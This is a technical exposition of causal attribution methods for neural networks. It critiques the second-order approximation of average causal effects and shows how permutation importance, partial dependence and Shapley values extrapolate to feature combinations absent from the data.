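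$$E[f \mid do(x_i = a)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j\sum_k H_{jk}\,C_{jk} = f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(HC),$$

where the trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

$\mu$ and $C$ should describe the features after the intervention. The other features keep their distribution (Corollary 2.1), so we can use their observed means and covariances. Feature $i$ no longer varies, so row $i$ and column $i$ of $C$ become zero. Keeping the observed values there would bring back the dependence that the intervention removes. For $f = x_1x_2$ with standardised features and a correlation of 0.9, this would add 0.9 to an answer that should be 0.

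The function $f = x_1x_2^2 + 2x_2x_3$ shows what the correction contributes. Let the features be standardised, with a covariance of 0.5 between $x_2$ and $x_3$, and set $x_1$ to 2. Then $\mu = (2, 0, 0)$, $f(\mu) = 0$, and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&4&2\\ 0&2&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&1&0.5\\ 0&0.5&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying matching entries and summing gives 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6, and half of that is 3, which is the exact interventional expectation. For a general value $a$, the formula gives $a + 1$, whereas mean filling gives 0 for every $a$ and would suggest that $x_1$ has no effect.

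### Algorithm 1 and its cost

Algorithm 1 in the paper applies the formula over the whole range of a feature:

1. Compute the means and covariances from the training data, and set row $i$ and column $i$ of the covariance matrix to zero.
2. Put the lowest value of the range into position $i$ of the mean vector.
3. Compute $f(\mu) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(HC)$ and store the result.
4. Raise the value by a fixed fraction of the range, and repeat the third step until it passes the top.

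The same covariance matrix can be used for every value of $a$, but the Hessian has to be recomputed each time because the network's curvature changes with $a$. Computing a Hessian for $k$ features takes about $k$ backward passes, which calculate derivatives, while joint sampling takes $n$ forward passes for $n$ rows. Chattopadhyay and colleagues expect the Hessian to require much less computation because $n$ is usually much larger than $k$, as on MNIST, where $k$ is 784 and $n$ is 60,000.

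That comparison assumes that joint sampling uses every row, but it could use a random sample. Sampling 1,000 rows would take about as much computation as one Hessian. Adding rows would reduce the sampling error, whereas more data would not reduce the error of the Taylor expansion. The formula still has the advantage of needing no individual records. Independent sampling doesn't need them either, but the formula also retains some of the dependence between the other features.

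### Avoiding the Hessian

The formula uses the Hessian only through the sum $\mathrm{Tr}(HC)$, and there is a way to get this sum from ordinary runs of the network. A covariance matrix splits into perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors $e_r$, each with a variance $\lambda_r$. Scaling each direction by its standard deviation gives vectors $v_r = \sqrt{\lambda_r}\,e_r$, and the sum becomes

$$\mathrm{Tr}(HC) = \sum_r v_r^T H v_r.$$

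Each term is the network's curvature along one direction. It can be estimated by taking a small step $\varepsilon$ forwards and backwards:

$$v_r^T H v_r \approx \frac{f(\mu + \varepsilon v_r) + f(\mu - \varepsilon v_r) - 2f(\mu)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

In the example above, the covariance matrix of $x_2$ and $x_3$ has variances of 1.5 and 0.5 along its two directions, which gives $v_1 = (0.866,\ 0.866)$ and $v_2 = (0.5,\ -0.5)$. The curvature is 6 along $v_1$ and 0 along $v_2$, so the sum is 6, as before.

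For a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report 0.04 seconds per computation with this shortcut and 3.04 seconds with the exact Hessian. They also plotted the two versions of the second-order term against each other for different values of $a$, and the points lay almost exactly on the diagonal, which confirms that the shortcut computes the term correctly. Testing whether the term approximates the true average well would require a comparison with joint sampling.

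The shortcut also weakens the argument that the approximation saves computation. With 784 features, it evaluates the network at 1,569 inputs: the mean, and two more for each direction. Joint sampling could use the same number of evaluations on 1,569 real rows, with no Taylor error. The paper describes the work as three forward passes, but two of these are batches with one input per direction.

Reimplementations of the method can suffer large rounding errors in single precision. The recommended step is $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, so the formula divides a tiny difference by $10^{-12}$. In double precision, rounding errors of about $10^{-16}$ grow to about $10^{-4}$, which is tolerable. In single precision, they start near $10^{-7}$ and grow to tens of thousands or more. Chattopadhyay and colleagues published their code for PyTorch, a software library that uses single precision by default.

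### The baseline and the causal regressors

The baseline of the ACE is the average over evenly spread values of the feature. Chattopadhyay and colleagues think the ideal baseline would be a point where the network's prediction is neutral between the classes. They avoid a fixed reference input such as all zeros because earlier work showed that it makes attributions depend on how the inputs are shifted and scaled. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any continuous distribution on an interval, so using it requires the fewest assumptions about which values people will set. For a feature with only two values, they use the expectation at 0 as the baseline.

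A feature whose curve is flat receives an attribution of zero everywhere. Unlike Shapley values, the attributions of different features need not sum to any particular value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this irrelevant to a causal measure because each attribution describes a separate intervention.

Computing the formula anew for every query would be slow, so they fit a polynomial to the stored results and call it a causal regressor. The fit uses Bayesian linear regression, and the degree of the polynomial is the one with the highest marginal likelihood, a criterion that penalises needless complexity. The attribution at any value of the feature is then the height of the polynomial minus its average, which follows from integration. (The paper's pseudocode gives the baseline as the plain integral. It equals the average only if the range has length 1, as it does for features scaled to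 run from 0 to 1. Otherwise one has to divide by the length.)

The regression also returns a variance, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues interpret as the model's confidence, and they advise computing more points where it is high. But the polynomial is fitted to points that contain no sampling noise, so a high variance can mean only that there are too few points or that a polynomial suits the curve badly. If the Taylor expansion is wrong in the same smooth way everywhere, the variance will be small even though the curve is wrong.

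### The Iris flowers and the synthetic sequences

The Iris dataset contains four measurements (the length and width of the petals and sepals) of 150 flowers from three species. Chattopadhyay and colleagues scaled each feature to the range from 0 to 1, trained a three-layer network to recognise the species and plotted a causal regressor for every feature and species. Small petals had a positive effect on the output for *Iris setosa*, medium ones on *versicolor* and large ones on *virginica*. As a check, they trained a decision tree, which can separate the species almost perfectly with a few thresholds. The network's curve for each species was strongly positive in the range of petal widths where the tree predicts that species. The order of the species reversed for sepal width, in both the curves and the raw data.

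The curves are plausible, but this is a weak check, because any reasonable method would show that large petals favour *virginica*. The paper does not compare the approximation with joint sampling, which would have tested it directly and needed only 150 runs for each value. The paper also claims that no other attribution method offers a global view of this kind, but Friedman's partial dependence function had offered one since 2001. A causal regressor is in effect an approximate partial dependence curve, shifted so that its average is zero.

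The second experiment used sequences in which the relevant features were known in advance. Each sequence had 10 to 15 numbers. The first three came from a normal distribution centred on 1 in class 1 and on −1 in class 0, and the rest were noise around 0. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that reads a sequence one number at a time, learned to tell the classes apart with 98.94% accuracy. Its outputs do not feed back into its inputs, so the formula for ordinary networks applies.

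To explain a single sequence, one evaluates each feature's ACE at its value in that sequence. For a test sequence, this gave about 0.5 for the first feature, 0.7 for the second and 0 for the others. Integrated gradients, which sums the output's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, gave about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the first three. The two methods differ on the third feature, which helps to define the class but might be unnecessary for the GRU.

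Chattopadhyay and colleagues settled the matter by replacing one feature at a time with noise around 0 and running the GRU on a million test sequences:

| Feature replaced | Predictions changed | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.01059 |
| first | 1,956 | 0.01068 |
| second | 9 | 0.01072 |
| third | 0 | 0.01059 |

They conclude that the GRU never uses the third feature, and the evidence for this is good for real sequences. The ranking of the first two is less clear, because replacing the first changes far more predictions but replacing the second raises the error slightly more. Nine changed labels could not raise an error rate by 0.00013, so this error presumably measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. The effects are all small because the features duplicate one another, so a network that loses one can still use the rest.

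They explain the integrated gradients result by saying that strong correlations between the features bias the method. This can't be quite right, because integrated gradients uses no data apart from the baseline and the input. If the GRU's output never depended on the third feature, the gradient with respect to that feature would be zero, and so would its attribution. The output must therefore depend on the third feature somewhere along the line between the baseline and the input, perhaps where the first two features are too weak to decide the class. Real sequences hardly ever contain such combinations of values.

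The paper illustrates a more general objection to integrated gradients with the function $f = ab$. With a baseline of (2, 2), integrated gradients attributes 3.5 to $a = 3$ when $b$ is 5 and 51 when $b$ is 100. The ACE averages over $b$, so it is the same in both cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on the question, since raising $a$ from 2 to 3 changes the output twenty times as much when $b$ is 100 as when $b$ is 5.

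### An average that resembles no data

The formula causes a problem on the synthetic sequences that the paper does not discuss. Each of the first three features has a mean of 0, but in the data all three are near 1 or all three are near −1. The formula therefore expands the network around the empty space between the two clusters.

A simple stand-in for the GRU shows how much this can matter. Let $f = \sigma(4(x_1 + x_2 + x_3))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Without the noise, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1 in half the rows and both −1 in the other half. The average output after intervening on $x_1$ is as follows.

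| Method | $x_1 = -1$ | $x_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filling | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Mean-and-covariance approximation | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Joint sampling | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Joint sampling finds almost no effect because $x_2$ and $x_3$ together outweigh $x_1$ in every row. Mean filling removes their influence, so $x_1$ appears to determine the output. The approximation gets the direction of the effect wrong. At $x_1 = 1$ the sigmoid is levelling off, so its curvature is negative, and the correction treats that curvature as constant out to the clusters. The result is 0.98 − 0.54 = 0.44.

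The GRU in the experiment did not necessarily behave this way. But the published maps show only positive contributions, so an attribution with the wrong sign would have appeared as a zero. A histogram of each feature, or better, a scatter plot of each correlated pair, is an easy way to check whether any data lie near the mean.

### ReLU networks and higher moments

The derivation assumes smooth activation functions, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues state. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which has a kink at zero. A network built from such units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. Its second derivatives are zero inside the regions and undefined on the borders, so the correction disappears and the formula reduces to mean filling. The Iris network used ReLU, so any curvature in its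 formula can come only from the output layer, for example from a softmax function that converts scores into probabilities.

The formula can give the wrong average for a ReLU unit, which the paper doesn't mention. If $x_2$ is standard normal, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$ averages about 0.198, but the formula gives 0 because the unit is off at the mean and its curvature there is zero. Such an error cancels from the ACE if it is the same for every value of $x_1$, but often it isn't. For $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ with independent standard normal features, raising $x_1$ from −1 to 0 raises the average output from 0.08 to 0.40, while the formula gives 0 at both values.

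There are two fairly simple remedies. One is to take a wider step in the eigenvector shortcut. With $\varepsilon = 1$ instead of $10^{-6}$, the two evaluations lie one standard deviation from the mean and can land on opposite sides of the kink. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$, the wider step gives 0.25 and the smaller one gives 0, while the exact value is 0.198. The other remedy uses only first derivatives. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) proves that the slope of the effect curve at $a$ equals the network's own slope with respect to that feature, averaged over the data with the feature set to $a$. This result needs no Taylor expansion. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ at $x_1 = -1$, the unit is on in the 16% of cases where $x_2$ exceeds 1, so the average slope is 0.16, which is correct. However, this method requires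 complete rows, which would also make joint sampling possible.

Smooth networks have a related problem, because a second-order expansion uses only the means and covariances of the features and ignores all higher moments. For example, if $f = x_1x_2^4$, with $x_1$ set to 2 and $x_2$ standard normal, the fourth power of $x_2$ averages 3, so the interventional expectation is 6. The formula gives 0, since the function and its second derivatives are all zero at $x_2 = 0$. Subtracting a baseline does not help, because the true ACE is also 6 when the baseline is averaged over a range of $x_1$ centred on 0. If $x_2$ were instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, its mean and variance would be the same, so the formula would still give 0, but the correct answer would be 2.

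The approximation can fail in the same way for ordinary activation functions when the weights are large. The unit $\sigma(5x_2 - 1)$ always lies between 0 and 1 and averages about 0.43 for a standard normal $x_2$. The formula adds a correction of 1.14 to the unit's value of 0.27 at the mean, giving 1.40. If the output is a probability, a value above 1 is at least easy to recognise as an error. The approximation works best when the network is nearly quadratic across the whole spread of the data, which is usually not true of a trained classifier with sharp boundaries between its classes.

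### Later tests and uses

The definition of the ACE has had more influence than the formula for computing it. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, list five later studies that follow the definition. Vineeth Balasubramanian, who helped develop the 2019 formula, later used it with Kancheti and other colleagues to check whether networks they had trained respected prior knowledge, such as the rule that race should have no direct effect on a prediction. They chose the formula because computing the expectation exactly requires summing over all values of the other features.

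One of their tests used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend within two years. For the input that codes a defendant as African American, the training reduced the measured deviation from a zero effect from 0.055 to 0.016, while accuracy fell only from 67.90% to 67.09%. If a network uses ReLU units, a measurement like this mostly describes one hypothetical defendant with average values for every other input. In the function $x_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$, where $x_2$ is standard normal, $x_1$ has no effect when $x_2$ is at its mean, but it does have an effect for the 16% of people whose $x_2$ exceeds 1. The training avoids this weakness because it penalises the network's slope at every training example.

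Reddy and colleagues tested the 2019 method against known causal effects. The figures below are average errors (root mean square), so lower is better.

| Dataset | 2019 method | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, three features | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Car fuel economy | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Lung cancer | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Protein signalling | 0.71 | 1.05 |

The target was the total effect on the real outcome, including any part that passes through other features, whereas the 2019 method assumes that no input affects another. The errors therefore have several causes, which the synthetic data help to separate. For a feature that affects the outcome only through other features, the error was 0.09, compared with 0.04 for a network designed to model such links. For a feature that acts only directly, the two errors were 0.11 and 0.10. At least in this case, omitting the links between inputs seems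 to have added more error than the Taylor expansion did.

The same study timed the computation for recurrent networks on three sets of simulated flight data. It also tried another replacement for the Hessian, $J^TJ$, where $J$ contains the network's first derivatives. The times are in minutes.

| Second-order term | Parking brake | Wing flap | Multiple faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian | 64.5 | 69.3 | 176 |
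| Eigenvector shortcut | 20 | 41 | 91 |
| $J^TJ$ | 18.5 | 24 | 48.5 |

The eigenvector shortcut was two to three times as fast as the exact Hessian, far less than the factor of 76 on MNIST. Reddy and colleagues point out that computing the means and covariances for recurrent networks also takes considerable time, which the shortcut does not reduce.

The product $J^TJ$ is even faster to compute, but it approximates the wrong Hessian. The Gauss-Newton method uses it to approximate the Hessian of a squared error, whereas the formula needs the Hessian of the network's output, which can be entirely different. For $f = x_1x_2$ with $x_1$ set to $a$ and a standardised $x_2$, the output averages 0 for every $a$, and the exact formula gives 0. With $J^TJ$ the correction becomes $a^2/2$, so $x_1$ falsely appears to have a U-shaped effect. The correction can also never be negative. Reddy and colleagues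 found that their approximations resembled the exact results in many of their plots, but this is weak support for a term that is wrong even for a function as simple as $x_1x_2$.

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, object that the 2019 method works only for deep networks and requires access to their structure and weights. Both points are true of the method as originally described, but the eigenvector shortcut works for any smooth model that can be run on chosen inputs. Khademi and Honavar instead estimate the effects from recorded inputs and outputs, using statistical weights that make the feature of interest independent of the others. This makes sense when only the records are available, but someone who can run the model can set the feature directly and does not need to estimate what would have happened.

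More recent work tends to keep intervening on the network but drop the expansion. Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, replace chosen features of an actual input with a fixed baseline value and compare the network's responses before and after, so they need neither means nor covariances. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead measures how much of the output's variation originates in each feature. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) applies the ACE to whole layers of a network that controls a machine. It adds a small random offset to the weights of each layer, estimates the expected change in the tracking error and updates the layer whose offset reduces that error the most.

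## Predictions on feature combinations that the data never contain

Mean filling, joint sampling and independent sampling evaluate the network on combinations of features that are rare or absent in real data. The network returns an output for these inputs, but training may have barely constrained that output. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions on all real data and still receive very different attributions.

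### What training leaves undetermined

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the network's average error over the training rows. If a function $h$ equals zero wherever there are data, the networks $f$ and $f + h$ have the same training loss. They also have the same test loss if the test rows lie on the same manifold, but they can differ by any amount elsewhere.

The simplest case has two features that are equal in every row, $x_2 = x_1$, such as the readings of two sensors that measure the same temperature. Consider the family of models

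$$f_c(x) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

The bracket is zero on every row, so all values of $c$ give identical predictions, and no amount of such data can determine $c$. Suppose both features have mean zero, $c = 5$, and $x_1$ is set to 1. Joint sampling leaves $x_2$ with its mean of 0, so the average output is 1 + 5 × (1 − 0) = 6. Conditional sampling sets $x_2$ to 1 as well, so the output is 1 + 5 × (1 − 1) = 1. Changing $c$ changes the result under joint sampling but not under conditional sampling.

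| $c$ | Model | Joint sampling, $x_1 = 1$ | Conditional sampling, $x_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $6x_1 - 5x_2$ | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | $-x_1 + 2x_2$ | −1 | 1 |

The models are linear, so mean filling and independent sampling agree with joint sampling. Shapley values differ in the same way. For the input (1, 1), conditional sampling attributes 0.5 to each feature for every $c$, while joint sampling with $c = 5$ attributes 6 to $x_1$ and −5 to $x_2$. In general, the joint-sampling attribution for $x_1$ is $2(1 + c)$ times the conditional one, and this factor can be any number. Sarpong and Commey, crediting Janzing and colleagues, give the more general result that the two kinds of Shapley value can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated.

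The data do not determine $c$, so its value in a trained model depends on how the model was trained. Suppose gradient descent fits $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ to an outcome equal to $x_1$. The two features are equal in every row, so the loss has the same slope with respect to both weights, and each step changes them by the same amount. Training brings their sum to 1 but never changes their difference. Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 end up as 0.7 and 0.3, and swapping the starting weights swaps the final ones. Joint sampling then gives $x_1$ an effect of 0.7 or 0.3 depending on the random numbers that initialised the model. A penalty on large weights would pull both towards 0.5, but this would result from the penalty and would not be evidence about the sensors. A value as large as $c = 5$ would need starting weights that differ by 11, which is unlikely in a linear model. Deep networks that make the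 same predictions on the data can differ elsewhere in many more ways.

Real features are rarely identical, and small differences between them let the data constrain $c$, but a precise estimate can take many rows when the correlation is strong. Suppose the sensors' readings have a standard deviation of 1 and differ from each other by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Using $c = 1$ when the truth is $c = 0$ adds 0.01 to the mean squared error, although it doubles the effect of $x_1$ under joint sampling. If the outcome also contains noise with a variance of 1, least squares estimates $c$ with a standard error of about 1 from 100 rows and 0.1 from 10,000.

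### The ten-feature simulation

A simulation can show how much this matters for trained models, because the researcher knows the function that generated the data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, ran several, mainly to study permutation importance. Leo Breiman introduced this measure in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One shuffles the values of feature $j$ across the rows and records how much the model's total loss $L$ increases:

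$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl[ L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr) \Bigr]$$

Here $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ after the shuffle. Shuffling pairs each value of feature $j$ with the other features of a random row, so permutation importance evaluates the model on the same kinds of combinations as joint sampling, but it averages losses instead of outputs. Hooker and colleagues apply the same criticism to partial dependence and ICE plots. In one of their examples, a model has inputs for gender and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy input produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

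The outcome in their main simulation is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise with a standard deviation of 0.1:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

Every feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and all are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$. Hooker and colleagues linked these two with a Gaussian copula, drawing a pair of normal variables with correlation $\rho$ and replacing each with its percentile, which keeps both features uniform. When $\rho$ is 0.9, the correlation between the features is about 0.89. They drew 2,000 rows, trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and ranked the features by importance from 1 (least) to 10 (most). They repeated this with fresh data and averaged the ranks.

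From least to most important, the correct order given by the coefficients is the irrelevant $x_6$, then $x_7$, $x_8$, a five-way tie between $x_1$ and $x_5$ inclusive, $x_9$ and $x_{10}$. All three models recovered this order when $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent. With $\rho = 0.9$, linear regression still did, but the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and frequently above $x_9$, which has a larger one. These errors are fairly large. Importance in this setting is proportional to the squared coefficient, so $x_1$ overtakes $x_9$ only if its importance is overestimated by at least 44% relative to that of $x_9$.

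Such mistakes matter when researchers use the ranking to select features. Someone who repeatedly drops the least important feature and retrains could keep two near-duplicates and discard features that predict the outcome better.

Hooker and colleagues also tested whether more data would solve the problem. They lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and tried seven values of $\rho$ from 0 to 0.9 and six sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even modest correlations lifted the two features above those with a coefficient of 1. The effect was strongest for Breiman's original "out-of-bag" version of the measure, which tests each tree on rows that it was not trained on. Larger samples removed the error when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the average rank fell as the sample grew but never dropped below 5. The correct rank is 4, since $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_8$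 tie for third to fifth place. (The text of the paper gives 5 as the correct value, but the caption of the figure gives 4.)

### Why linear regression kept the right order

Theorem 1 in the paper explains the success of linear regression. For a linear model fitted by least squares, with squared error as the loss, the average permutation importance over all shuffles is

$$E_\pi[VI_j] = 2N\,\hat\beta_j^2\,s_j^2.$$

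Here $N$ is the number of rows, $\hat\beta_j$ is the fitted coefficient and $s_j^2$ is the variance of feature $j$ in those rows. The proof takes three steps:

1. Shuffling feature $j$ changes the prediction for row $i$ by $\hat\beta_j$ times the change in the feature. The squared error therefore grows by the square of that change, plus a cross term that contains the row's original error.
2. Least squares makes the original errors sum to zero and leaves them uncorrelated with every feature, so the cross term averages to zero.
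3. The squared difference between two randomly chosen values of a feature averages twice its variance, which gives the factor of 2.

The correlation between the features does not appear in the result. By the same theorem, partial dependence and ICE curves are straight lines with slope $\hat\beta_j$.

Linear regression was evaluated on the same unrealistic inputs as the forest and the network. Its predictions were correct there because the true function is linear everywhere, so the slopes it learned from the data also hold in regions without data. If the true function had been nonlinear in those regions, linear regression would have been wrong there too, and no one could have detected the error from the data.

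The theorem also takes the fitted coefficients as given. When $x_2 = x_1$ in every row, least squares cannot determine them, and the importance of $x_1$ depends on which $c$ the software returns. The simulation was far from this case, since with 2,000 rows and so little noise, the standard error of the coefficient of $x_1$ is only about 0.02, even at $\rho = 0.9$. Hooker and colleagues conclude that permutation methods produce a large bias only when a flexible model is fitted to correlated features. A linear model fitted to nearly identical features can still give a badly wrong answer on any one dataset, but its coefficients scatter around the true ones.

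### How forests and neural networks extrapolate

In a smaller simulation, Hooker and colleagues generated the outcome as $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, so $x_2$ had no influence on it. They linked the two features with $\rho = 0.9$, trained a forest on 200 rows and repeated the procedure 100 times. On a plot of $x_1$ against $x_2$, the data form a band along the diagonal and leave two corners empty. The forest's predictions correctly depended on $x_1$ alone within the band, but they depended on both features in the empty corners.

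The cause is how a decision tree divides the plot into rectangular leaves, each of which contains some training rows and predicts their average outcome. A leaf that covers the corner with high $x_1$ and low $x_2$ must therefore stretch to one end of the band. A leaf that reaches the top right contains rows with high $x_1$ and predicts a high outcome, while one that reaches the bottom left predicts a low outcome. Both kinds of leaf occur because a forest considers only a random selection of features at each split, and $x_2$ is a good substitute for $x_1$ on the training data.

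Suppose three quarters of the trees predict 0.9 at the point (0.9, 0.1) and the rest predict 0.1. The forest then returns 0.7, although the correct value is 0.9. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many rows into corners like this one and changes their predictions, so an irrelevant feature appears to matter.

This mechanism explains why $x_2$ gains importance, but both correlated features gained importance in the ten-feature simulation. Hooker and colleagues add that $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a stronger combined signal when they move together, so the trees split on them more often. At a correlation of 0.89, the variance of $x_1 + x_2$ is almost twice its value for independent features.

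Hooker and colleagues trained 100 neural networks, each with 20 hidden units, on the same data and calculated the standard deviation of their predictions at every point of the plot. The predictions agreed closely along the band where the data lie but diverged away from it. Hooker and colleagues suspected that this resembles the way high-degree polynomials oscillate wildly beyond the range of their data.

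Such disagreement is enough to inflate permutation importance. If a network's predictions for the shuffled rows contain an extra error that is unrelated to the outcome, the average squared error rises by the variance of that error, whether the individual predictions are too high or too low. A partial dependence curve averages outputs, so errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, but errors shared by many rows remain. In the ten-feature simulation with $\rho = 0.9$, the networks' ICE curves were far from the true lines even after averaging over 50 repetitions, and an explanation of a single network does not benefit from that averaging.

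Regression forests and neural networks also differ in how large their errors can be. A regression forest can only return averages of training outcomes, so its predictions never leave the observed range. Neural networks have no such limit in general. A ReLU network, for example, is linear along any direction beyond the last kink, so its error can keep growing with distance from the data.

In the first version of their paper, *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) trained a random forest on real data with 14 features to predict the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high by out-of-bag permutation importance, but quite low when they shuffled temperature and retrained the forest. A researcher who selected features by permutation importance might have kept temperature and dropped the year. The difference in rank does not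 prove that extrapolation was the cause, because a retrained forest can also replace temperature with other features that carry the same information.

### Whether the attribution is faithful to the network

Someone who favours joint sampling can accept all these results and still defend the method. The model $6x_1 - 5x_2$ returns 6 when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, so an effect of 6 correctly describes that model, however rarely the input occurs. The argument of Janzing and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, since their interventions apply only to the program's inputs.

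The defence is strongest for $c = -1$, where the model is $x_2$. Joint sampling gives $x_1$ an effect of 0, which is right because the model does not use it. Conditional sampling gives it an effect of 1, and an answer like that would mislead an auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a particular input.

Behaviour off the manifold can also matter in practice. Suppose the two temperature sensors agreed throughout training and the first later reads one degree too high. The output rises by 6 if $c = 5$ and by 1 if $c = 0$. Joint sampling would have revealed this sensitivity before the fault occurred, but conditional sampling would have given the same result for both models.

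Sarpong and Commey take the opposite view, writing that a model's behaviour on such inputs is "extrapolation, not interpretation" and that its predictions there are undefined in a deeper sense. But the output is well defined, since anyone can run the model and see it. The data just contain no correct outcome to compare it with. Whether that is a problem depends on whether the attribution is supposed to describe the model or the outcome it predicts.

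Hooker and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. They contrast their work with a "model audit", which treats a trained model as fixed and summarises its behaviour. They treat a feature's importance in the trained model as an estimate of its importance in the true function, and their evidence of bias concerns that estimate. A forest that ranks $x_1$ above $x_9$ does respond more strongly to shuffling $x_1$, so the ranking is wrong only as a claim about the formula that generated the data.

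This defense of joint sampling means giving up such claims wherever they depend on unsupported combinations. The models with $c = 0$ and $c = 5$ fit every observation equally well, so the difference between an effect of 1 and an effect of 6 cannot be evidence about the outcome. The causal reading of partial dependence that Zhao and Hastie describe has the same problem, because the back-door formula averages $E[Y \mid x_1, x_2]$ over all values of $x_2$. The data can only supply this quantity if each value of $x_1$ occurs with all the values of $x_2$ in the average, a condition called positivity or overlap. When $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the data contain no outcomes for $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so the model has to extrapolate even if the causal diagram is correct.

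The attribution may also not hold for another model trained on the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 models that differed only in their random seeds. The ranking of two features by their SHAP values was unstable for 102 pairs of features, or 23%, and for the worst pair the order was close to random. Changing the test rows along with the seed raised the share to 37%. In simulated data, the instability grew with the correlation between the features. The training settings suggest that the models were boosted trees, so the percentages may not apply to neural networks, but the plots of disagreement between networks by Hooker and colleagues suggest that networks have a similar problem.

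It therefore seems sensible to train a network several times and compare the attributions before drawing conclusions about the world. Large differences between equally accurate networks show that the data do not determine the attributions. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models of the same type can share the same bias. For example, all the forests in the simulation failed to fully separate the effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the empty corners.

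Reliance on off-manifold points also leaves explanations open to deliberate manipulation, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

### How often attribution methods leave the data

For two normal features, one can calculate how often joint sampling produces an unusual combination. Let a row count as unusual if $x_2$ lies more than two standard deviations from its expected value given $x_1$. About 5% of real rows meet this definition. The share among rows with a shuffled $x_1$ depends on the correlation:

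| Correlation | Unusual rows after shuffling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 84% |

The same figures apply to features linked by a Gaussian copula if one measures the distance on the underlying normal scale. About half the rows that Hooker and colleagues used to judge $x_1$ and $x_2$ at $\rho = 0.9$ were therefore unusual in this sense. The share can be higher with more than two correlated features, because a row can then be unrealistic in more ways.

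Measured spectra are an extreme case, because neighbouring wavelengths are highly correlated. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) considers models that infer physical properties from a spectrum. According to the paper, when one input varies and the rest stay fixed, as in an ICE plot, some or even most of the resulting spectra can be physically impossible, and the model's response to them is unstable. Drawing the replacement values from real spectra, as SHAP does, helps only partly, because values taken from different spectra rarely form a coherent spectrum.

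*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses three measures of how far altered inputs are from the data. The first checks whether an altered sequence falls where the estimated density of real sequences is low. The other two, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the maximum mean discrepancy, compare the whole set of altered sequences with the whole set of real ones. By both, the method that the paper advocates stayed significantly closer to the data than conventional masking, which blanks out parts of a sequence. Such scores are useful for comparing methods, but a small average distance can hide a minority of very unrealistic inputs, and density estimates become unreliable as the number of features grows. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found a similar problem in image classifiers when pixels are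 removed.

Integrated gradients can evaluate a network on inputs unlike any in the data, even when the baseline and the input are both real. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) examines this problem for genetic data, where a feature typically counts the copies of a variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2). A straight line between two people passes through fractional counts, which nobody has. Rounding each feature to a valid value removes the fractions but may still produce a combination that no person in the data carries. Averaging over many real baselines does not solve the problem either, because the data still do not support the points between each baseline and the input.

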